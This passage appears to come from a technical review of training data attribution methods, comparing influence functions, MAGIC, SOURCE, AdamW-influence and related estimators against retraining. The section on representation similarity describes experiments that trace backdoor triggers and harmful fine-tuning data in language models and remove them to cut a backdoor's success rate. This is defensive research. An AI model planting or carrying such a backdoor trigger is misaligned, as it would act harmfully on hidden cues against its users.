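For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with γ = 0, this gives θ a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The covariance between θ and the loss on 10 is −6 × 1/5 = −1.2, the same value the influence formula gave. More generally, if the distribution is close to Gaussian, its covariance matrix is (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss, and the leading term of the sampled covariance is the damped influence formula. The sampled covariance also includes effects of higher derivatives.

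Kreer and colleagues draw the samples as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the losses on the training examples and queries of interest. This needs no gradients.
3. Draw a random batch of training data and update the weights by w ← w − (ε/2)[c∇L(w) + γ(w − θ̂)] + noise. L is the average loss on the batch, ε is the step size, c is the weight given to the data, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε.
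4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, usually in several independent chains, and compute the covariances from the recorded losses.

In theory c equals the number of training examples, but in practice it is another setting to tune. The CIFAR-10 experiment used c = 200 and γ = 10,000. Under the Gaussian approximation, this is equivalent to adding damping of 10,000/200 = 50 to the curvature of the average loss, whereas the researchers ran EK-FAC with damping of 0.00000001. The sampled scores would therefore resemble gradient similarity in directions with curvature far below 50. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that c and γ partly define the quantity they estimate and that they have no principled way to choose these settings.

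They tested the scores by retraining ResNet-9, which has about 2 million parameters, on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The sampled scores matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, doing slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones. Both methods beat gradient dot products and single-model TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster. However, the retrained networks had only one pass over the data, while the network that supplied the scores had eight.

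The language model results were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, gradient dot products 0.198 and the sampled scores 0.110. The last figure was the best from a wide search over settings, and a developer who couldn't retrain models would have no way to run that search. On ResNet-9, the sampled scores were stable across settings once sampling had converged. Kreer and colleagues attribute the worse results to the difficulty of sampling for language models. Another possible cause is that they varied only the attention weights while sampling, although fine-tuning changed every weight.

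These figures are also hard to compare with LDS values from other papers. Kreer and colleagues' formula correlates across queries for each subset, rather than across subsets for each query, so an estimator can gain by predicting which queries are hard regardless of the data.

The largest model they sampled was Pythia-2.8B, with 2.8 billion parameters, and they did not retrain it. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, though much of EK-FAC's time went on preparation that further queries could reuse. Sampling also gives a score for every pair of tokens, and tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", had strongly correlated losses. This pattern is plausible, but it doesn't establish that removing texts containing one token would change the model's loss on the other.

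### Training towards and away from an output

The influence formula is symmetric in the query and training gradients, apart from its scale. One can therefore train the model briefly on the query and measure how the losses on the training examples change, instead of the reverse. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take a text that the model generated and update two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They score each training example by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

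For small movements δ in opposite directions, the difference in loss is about 2∇L(z) · δ, and the second-order terms cancel. Scoring needs no gradients for individual training examples, but each query requires two passes through the scored data. The method still uses some curvature information, because each update divides the gradient by a diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so an example that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

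Berdoz and colleagues mostly use a local test, in which they take one gradient step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of the output changes in either direction. With the top three examples on a GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the average change was 101 per cent for the two copies together, 83 per cent for only the copy that moved away, and 23 per cent for only the copy that moved towards the text. This test resembles the scoring method, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the examples had never been in the training set.

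They also retrained a model from scratch on 2 million tokens of literary text. For each of four generated outputs, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training blocks, at most 0.6 per cent of the data. Loss on the outputs rose more than when they removed blocks chosen by TrackStar, a word-matching search or a text-embedding model. This suggests that many of the top blocks had supported the outputs, even though the scores have no sign. But seed noise could easily affect a comparison of only four outputs. The blocks also overlapped by half, so deleting one could leave all its text in its neighbours.

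### Representation similarity and category labels

Representation similarity, which often uses only final-layer activations, doesn't estimate the effect of a training step. It still easily beat gradient-based methods in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; later published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025).

The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They set three kinds of task:

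- finding harmful examples in a mixed dataset, given a harmful answer from the model
- finding training examples of the same class as a test example, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem
- finding examples that contain the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes the model behave harmfully

They compared representation similarity with gradient dot products, LiSSA and DataInf, a closed-form approximation of the influence formula. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example came from the expected category. These are the percentages for Llama2-7b.

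| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, half of the dataset | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8 per cent of the dataset | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One backdoor trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

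In the second row, picking at random would find a harmful example 8 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 0.1 per cent suggests that the method systematically favours benign examples. Large gradients could cause this, in which case cosine similarity might have helped. On Mistral-7b with 8 per cent harmful data, the top example by representation similarity was harmful 96 per cent of the time, but the top 20 contained only about 16 per cent of the harmful examples.

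Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of influence functions, one of which is approximation error. They argue that LoRA models have a low-rank Hessian, so the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the influence formula reduces to a gradient dot product. This would explain why LiSSA and dot products have almost identical scores in the table. But low rank alone does not make the damped inverse close to I/λ. With damping of 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, whereas I/λ gives 10. The argument works only if the damping is much larger than the curvature, and it would then be a criticism of the settings rather than the influence formula.

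They also blame uncertain convergence. As fine-tuning continued, the accuracy of gradient-based scores fluctuated, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The fluctuation is a problem for anyone who has only one checkpoint.

The explanation Li and colleagues consider most fundamental is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered changed by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other. The influence formula, however, multiplies the change in weights by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have completely different predicted effects. Their measurements don't test whether those predictions are accurate.

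A larger problem with the tasks is that Li and colleagues assumed the harmful examples were the most influential ones for a harmful answer, and did not measure the effect of removing them. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples made the model unsafe, so they matter as a group, but removing any one of 20 similar examples may change very little. A chat model's activations can also distinguish harmful requests from recipes or arithmetic whether or not a particular example affected its later behaviour. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well a method recognises a category, which is useful for cleaning a dataset, but they do not measure causal effect.

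In their one training test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. The examples chosen by representation similarity gave better results on emotion and grammar. This supports using representation similarity to choose training data for a known task, but the test doesn't measure what any example contributed to the original model.

Two experiments in Li and colleagues' 2026 paper test whether methods detect a training example's effect rather than just its category. In the first, they gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of a set of CIFAR-10 images. A mislabelled photograph of a cat looks like any other photograph of a cat, but training on it has a different effect. They scored each method by average precision, which is higher when the mislabelled images are ranked nearer the top. Representation similarity scored 0.216, hardly better than 0.198 for random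 order. TracIn scored 0.602 when the query was the network's raw output for the correct class, but only 0.349 when it was the loss.

The other experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and a backdoor trigger that worked only in certain contexts. Some harmless training examples contained the same trigger in other contexts. Representation similarity had an average precision of 0.492, but it selected these harmless examples about twice as often as random choice did. TracIn's average precision was 0.872 when the query was the raw output for the answer token and 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of examples and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9 per cent to about 5 per cent, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Gradient similarity without the earlier checkpoints reached an average precision of only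 0.221 with the raw-output query.

Some of the failures in the 2024 paper may therefore have come from the choice of query or checkpoint. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that using a representation together with the gradient at that representation, without multiplying the two out, found harmful examples better than using either alone.

### Agreement between methods

Retraining takes so much compute that researchers sometimes compare estimators with each other instead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, internal activations, external text-embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

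Methods mostly resembled others in the same family, but only the two embedding models ranked the full set of documents similarly. Rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated, so searching by text embeddings is a poor substitute for gradient similarity. These patterns changed little between models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word overlap and embeddings. Gradient dot products and Hessian-adjusted gradients did well on this test, even though the correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about pairs of documents.

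But they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule could reverse the order, so a method that ranked every document backwards would score 100 per cent. Without reversals, 75 per cent agreement on pairs would mean a Kendall rank correlation of 0.5, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero implies that the two rankings run in the same direction for some queries and in opposite directions for others. A developer who substituted one ranking for the other wouldn't know which applied to a given query.

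An influence measure's agreement with text similarity can also be mistaken for accuracy. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents for queries to OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. EK-FAC's top 100 documents shared 11 per cent with the top 100 from a word-matching search, compared with 1 per cent for gradient dot products. The paper describes this as better influence measures agreeing more with text similarity. The overlap is far above chance, but it can't establish which influence measure is better, because the word-matching search would score 100 per cent on the same test.

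Two estimators can agree because they share an error. Most estimators in this section use the same trained weights, so anything unusual about that training run affects them all. Kreer and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC, the sampled scores and gradient dot products had similar LDS values within each seed, but the values varied substantially between seeds. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual training examples.

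## Differentiating through the training run: MAGIC and its approximations

In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom showed that first-order estimates can nearly match the results of retraining for three networks. Their method, MAGIC, computes almost exactly how each training example affected one particular run. Its accuracy rules out two explanations for the low scores of cheap estimators on these networks: that the retraining test is unreliable, and that no first-order estimate can predict retraining. MAGIC takes too much computation for most uses, but it shows how much accuracy the cheaper methods lose.

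### Working backwards from the query

MAGIC treats a training run as one long calculation whose inputs are the weights of the training examples. As in the single-run removal test, all randomness stays fixed. Write sₜ for the state of training after t steps. It contains the parameters and anything the optimiser remembers, such as its running averages of past gradients. Each step computes

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ), with gₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, sₜ),

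where the sum covers the examples in the batch, wᵢ is the weight of example i and hₜ is the optimiser's update rule. The query at the end of training is therefore a function f(w) of the data weights, and the influence of example i is ∂f/∂wᵢ. The classical formula finds this derivative by assuming that training reached a minimum. MAGIC applies the chain rule to the steps that training actually took.

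1. Compute the gradient of the query with respect to the final state. Call it Δ.
2. Load the state before the last step and the batch used in that step. For each example in the batch, calculate how a small change in its weight would have changed the result of the step, take the dot product with Δ, and add this to the example's score.
3. Replace Δ with the gradient of the query with respect to the state before the step.
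4. Move back one step and repeat until the start of training.

The two-step example from the discussion of TracIn shows what this adds. A weight θ starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. A step on the number 8 moves it to 4, and a step on 0 moves it back to 2. The query is the final θ, so Δ starts at 1. The step on 0 moves θ by −2, so 0 scores −2. That step also halves any earlier change in θ, so Δ becomes 0.5. The step on 8 moves θ by 4, so 8 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. Removing 8 does lower the final θ by 2, whereas TracIn scored it 4.

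The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and storing them all is impractical. For a model with a billion parameters, Adam's state takes 12 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, so 10,000 steps would fill 120 terabytes. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). As *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, explains, REPLAY saves a few checkpoints and reconstructs the states between them by rerunning the training steps. For T steps, it needs storage proportional to log T and about T + T log T training steps. The *Bergson* library adds a version that needs computation proportional only to T but stores about √T states. With 10,000 steps, one could save every hundredth state and rerun each stretch of 100 steps once.

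### How close the predictions come

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained ResNet-9 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 sequences of Wikipedia text, and used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 300,000 instructions and answers. They then removed random parts of the data, retrained with the same randomness, and computed the LDS.

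With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on ResNet-9, 0.97 on Gemma-2B and close to 1 on GPT-2. The best existing method reached about 0.25 on ResNet-9, and neither TRAK nor EK-FAC did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, so they needed no rescaling.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on TRAK and EK-FAC. People usually judge these methods by how well they predict the average over many seeds, but this comparison tests how well they predict the response of a single run. Some of their shortfall may come from effects peculiar to that run. Additivity can't explain the gap when removals are this small, because MAGIC's scores are additive too.

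Additivity matters more when removals are larger. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent. How quickly it falls depends on the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) computed exact scores for two models and retrained each 300 times per removal size.

| Model | LDS, 1 per cent removed | LDS, 5 per cent removed |
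|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 2,048 story excerpts | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Fine-tuning from a fixed checkpoint probably changes the model less than training from scratch, which would keep the model's response closer to linear. The two experiments also differ in data, optimiser and architecture, so this is only a plausible explanation.

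In the two-step example, the linear estimate fails when both training points are removed. MAGIC gives 8 a score of 2 and 0 a score of −2, so it predicts that θ will stay at 2, but θ falls to 0. The step on 0 lowered θ only because the step on 8 had raised it, and a first-order estimate has no term for this interaction. Even an exact influence function can therefore mispredict the effect of deleting a whole website or a fifth of the data.

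### The cost of each query

One MAGIC pass estimates how removing each training example would affect a single query, whereas retraining measures how one removal affects every query. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is far less than retraining a million times to find out which of a million documents led to one output, but 50 outputs would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Their running time barely grows with more queries, so MAGIC would lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

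*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* adds that the software that speeds up ordinary training, such as FlashAttention, had no equivalent for differentiating through a backward pass. Some of the overhead may therefore come from immature software.

Several queries can also share a backward pass. If the pass starts from a weighted sum of query gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. Chen and colleagues measure a few such combinations and estimate each query's scores by projecting them onto the results, which takes one extra pass forwards through training for each combination. They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error in the recovered scores, while SPELL gives every query equal weight because LDS also weights queries equally.

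They tested both on 500 queries. The table compares SPELL with the simpler strategy of measuring some queries individually and projecting the rest onto those results. All figures are LDS values with 1 per cent of the data removed.

| Model | SPELL, 50 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | 50 individual queries | Exact scores, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.995 |

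On ResNet-9, MAGE with 100 passes recovered the scores with a relative error of only 16 per cent, but its LDS was 0.34. Queries with large scores dominate the squared error, so it can be low even when MAGE's estimates for the other queries are poor. Both methods save much computation but lose most of MAGIC's advantage in accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not compare them with EK-FAC or TRAK, so it is unclear whether a developer with hundreds of queries should prefer them.

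### Training has to be smooth

Extrapolating from a tiny change in an example's weight to full removal works only if the derivative stays roughly constant in between. Ilyas and Engstrom call a training procedure smooth if small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double the change in the query. If the query changes erratically instead, even an exact derivative can be useless for predicting the effect of removing an example.

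Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no additive method can predict retraining for them. One can often find a smooth variant, though it may take some work. For the language models, they altered Adam, which divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of its squared gradient. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero, so they added a small constant inside the square root. They used 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2, which limits the slope to 5,000, and 10⁻⁶ for Gemma, which limits it to 500.

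A simpler solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there. MAGIC then can't assign any influence to the data used in those first steps. This hardly matters for fine-tuning, where training already starts from a working model, but it makes any account of pretraining incomplete.

MAGIC can explain a model only if the investigator has the original data, their order and a way to repeat the run exactly. If the original training procedure was not smooth, the investigator can train a smooth substitute and explain that very accurately, but the explanation may not apply to the model people are using.

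### SOURCE divides the run into segments

Before MAGIC, no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae and colleagues. Their 2024 method, SOURCE, approximates unrolling using a few checkpoints.

Under plain gradient descent, an example pushes the parameters in one direction when training uses it, and later steps shrink the push. Along a direction with curvature σ, each step with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − ησ, so after K steps about e^(−ηKσ) of it remains. SOURCE divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient, curvature and learning rate as constant within each one. The pushes from the K steps of a segment then add up to

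(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

times the example's average gradient along that direction, divided by the number of training examples. The influence formula has 1/σ instead. The table shows the difference for a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps.

| Curvature σ | Influence formula, 1/σ | SOURCE | Damped formula, 1/(σ + 0.1) | Share left after 100 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.005% |
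| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 | 99% |

In the low-curvature direction, the influence formula gives the distance the parameters would eventually move, but 100 steps cover only about 1 per cent of it. Stopping training after K steps has nearly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, just as stopping an iterative solver early does. This gives researchers a damping value they would otherwise have to tune. It also makes the damped influence function approximately a special case of SOURCE with a single segment.

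The last column shows that later training erases an early example's effect in high-curvature directions but preserves it in low-curvature ones. SOURCE can therefore attribute a final model's behaviour to data from an earlier stage of training, which the influence formula cannot do.

Bae and colleagues estimate the curvature with EK-FAC at six checkpoints, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces this to three times as much. SOURCE estimates the average effect over random batch orders, so it does not need a record of when training used each example.

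SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions of influence functions fail. When Bae and colleagues stopped training after three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. They also trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, then on digits at a fifth angle, and asked how the earlier images affected predictions about the later ones. In both kinds of test, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods, even when those averaged over ten models. But when they removed a single training example instead of a group, every method's correlation with retraining dropped sharply.

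The *Bergson* comparison of TrackStar and EK-FAC on GPT-2, which used 400 retrained models, also included MAGIC and SOURCE. It used Ilyas and Engstrom's settings except for the batch size, which they did not report, and the constant in Adam's square root. The table gives averages over 50 queries.

| Method | Spearman correlation (LDS) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
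| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The squared Spearman correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in the retrained models' ranks each method accounts for. It is about 97 per cent for MAGIC, 15 per cent for SOURCE, 7 per cent for EK-FAC and 3 per cent for TrackStar. Using several checkpoints, as SOURCE does, therefore recovers only a small part of what EK-FAC misses. SOURCE predicts an average over batch orders, so it could score poorly on one run even if its average were right. The experiment does not separate this effect from errors in the curvature or errors caused by assuming that each segment is uniform.

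*Bergson* recommends the method closest to full unrolling that the available computing power allows. Its developers have run MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters to filter individual tokens. When a company publishes only a model's final weights, others can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to their own fine-tuning runs.

### Using the wrong optimiser

Unrolling can also fail when its formula assumes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. Deng and colleagues studied this problem in SGD-influence, which assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. To predict the effect of leaving an example out of one step, SGD-influence multiplies the example's gradient by I − ηH for every later step, where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. A recent implementation estimates how each example changed the final parameters and reuses those estimates, so new queries do not need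 another pass through training.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The effect of removing a training example can differ greatly between Adam and plain gradient descent, even in a single step. Suppose a batch contains two examples whose gradients for some parameter are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. Removing the first example lowers the average to 0.5 if the sum is still divided by two, so plain gradient descent would take a step a quarter as long. But Adam's first step divides the gradient by its absolute value, so the step's length equals the learning rate with or without the example. Removing the example therefore has no immediate effect on this parameter, although it changes the running averages that Adam uses later.

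Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks how a change in the gradient carries through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence. The main matrix in both methods grows with the square of the number of parameters, so on language models Deng and colleagues compute AdamW-influence on ten small random selections of parameters and average the scores.

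The comparison of methods used the one-example form of the single-run removal test, with 50 random removals per language model. GPT-2 trained for three epochs on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, and Llama 3.2-1B trained for one epoch on 512 instructions and answers. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
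| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser raised every correlation by at least 70 per cent. A control experiment confirms that the gain comes from the match, not from the new formula being better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained a small image classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

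Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation. Each step adds some error, more at higher learning rates, and the errors accumulate until the end of the run. Scores for examples used in the last few steps are therefore almost perfect, while those for early examples can be poor. Doubling the data for GPT-2 with 256-token sequences lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest.

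The best figures therefore come from runs in which training changed the model least. The Llama run lasted only 64 steps, but the learning rate was set to rise over the first 100, so it never reached the value in the table. Developers usually want to explain training that changed the model more than this.

Deng and colleagues derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. On small image classifiers, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameters. If this also holds for language models, a developer could tell which scores to distrust. They also found that when choosing training data, looking only a few steps ahead can work better than following the whole run. On one classifier, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps worked best at 0.0001.

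### Thirty thousand steps of arithmetic

The successful tests of MAGIC used fairly short training runs, with 600 steps for ResNet-9 and 288 for GPT-2 in *Bergson*. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models trained on a mixture of web text and four kinds of synthetic data: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in the synthetic training data.

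For a model with 86 million parameters, the full run took 30,518 steps. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which would multiply it by at least 10⁵³ over the whole run. But 32-bit floating-point numbers can't exceed about 10³⁸, so 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the gradient at each backward step made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives and hardly predicted the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure came from only 12 retrained models, so neither differs significantly from zero, though a moderate correlation is also possible. Increasing the constant in Adam's square root to 10⁻⁴ or more did not help, because the model then failed to learn any arithmetic.

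Lee and colleagues had much more success with short stretches of training. They took four checkpoints from a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They then repeated each stretch 48 times with a random 1 per cent of the data removed.

| Test problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 |
| 17 | 0.863 |
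| 89 | 0.992 |
| 174 | 0.991 |

Scores were least accurate when the model was just starting to solve problems. With the smaller model, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 for stretches of 100 steps to 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also had a strong effect, and Lee and colleagues didn't fully separate it from length, so these numbers don't give a general limit. Scores for a short stretch also explain little about how the model acquired the skill. The number of problems solved changed by only a few within these stretches, so the scores explain a gradual fall in loss rather than the later jump in accuracy.

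For comparison, Lee and colleagues scored the same data by gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint. On six stretches, its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99. Gradient similarity ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which would have convinced someone who looked only at the top results, even though the scores had almost no relation to the effects of removing the data.

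Even accurate rankings did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks of text while changing the batch size, the optimiser or the constant in Adam's square root, and the rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave similar results. If the correlation between any two runs were 0.05, exact scores from one run would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the average over many runs, and reaching 0.9 would require averaging scores from about 80 runs. MAGIC's scores can therefore be a poor guide to which documents to include in the next run, even when they are nearly perfect for the run they were computed on.

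Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. In most of the stretches, worked examples and isolated facts appeared among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks about twice as often as expected from their share of the data, but they were almost as common among the most harmful 5 per cent. These counts show which kinds of data strongly affect the loss, but not whether removing them would improve the model. To test this, Lee and colleagues deleted each kind in turn and trained for eight epochs, using three seeds. Without worked examples, which shared the format of the test, the model solved none of the 200 problems. It solved 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code and 144 without descriptions in words, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random.

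## Retraining the same data with different random seeds

Because of seed noise, "the effect of an example" can mean its effect in one run or its average effect over many runs. These can differ, as in the invented numbers below, which give the loss on one query after training with and without one document, for four seeds.

| Seed | Loss with the document | Loss without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
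| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | +0.1 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.35 | +0.1 |

The document helps on average, since removing it raises the loss by 0.1, but it does harm with seed 3. If an experimenter used seed 4 to train the model with the document and seed 3 to train the model without it, they would measure a change of −0.5, mostly from switching seeds.

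Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ as

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f),

where f is the query value after retraining and E averages over seeds. If an estimator predicts that the loss without the document will be 2.45, its squared distance from the average is 0.01 and the variance between seeds is 0.0525, for a total of 0.0625. A perfect estimator would predict 2.35 and still have an expected error of 0.0525.

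### How often noise hides a single example

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat a trained model as a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data. The effect of removing an example is then random too, and they asked how often its mean is large compared with its variation.

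They used tiny datasets, with either 150 training images of three handwritten digits or 500 from CIFAR-10, so that they could test every pair of training and test images. They trained with and without each training image using ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They then used a t-test to compute a p-value for each pair. The p-value is high when noise could easily account for the measured effect, and researchers usually call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

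| Network and training data | What varied between seeds | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional, 150 digits | Batch order | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional, 150 digits | Starting weights | 0.331 |
| Two-layer convolutional, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Starting weights | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional, all 60,000 MNIST digits | Starting weights | 0.761 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA, 150 digits | Batch order | 0.786 |

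Most effects of single training images could not be distinguished from random variation between training runs, except when the starting weights were fixed and both the network and the dataset were small. In every experiment with a convolutional network on the small datasets, some pairs of training and test images showed a reliable effect, but almost none did with the transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such low-noise pairs, but finding them requires the repeated retraining that attribution is meant to avoid.

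The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so averages of 0.7 or more suggest this test was too cautious. This may be because runs with and without an image shared their starting weights, while the variance formula treats the runs as unrelated.

A high p-value also doesn't mean the effect is zero. Suppose removing a document changes the loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. The experimenter would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

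Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ran a test with many more seeds. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single training examples, and used unrolling to predict the effect of each removal. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was near zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid.

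Averaging over models does not make every estimator agree with retraining. Nguyen and colleagues averaged influence function and gradient similarity scores over 50 sampled models and found no useful correlation with the average effect of retraining. The correlation was higher for low-noise pairs but still weak. The scores agreed much better with the effect of one extra training step, as Wei and colleagues also found for gradient similarity. Some of the disagreement with retraining therefore comes from the estimators.

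A score that is stable across seeds can also be misleading. On the 150 digits, gradient cosines had a mean p-value of 0.003, while the retraining effects they were meant to predict had a mean p-value of 0.331. Checking only the stability of the cosines would have led to far too much confidence in them.

### Changes in the spread of outcomes

The average effect of removing a training example, even when measured precisely, can leave out what a developer needs to know. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two harmful examples whose removal gives the same average gain. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. A developer who will retrain once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove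 the second.

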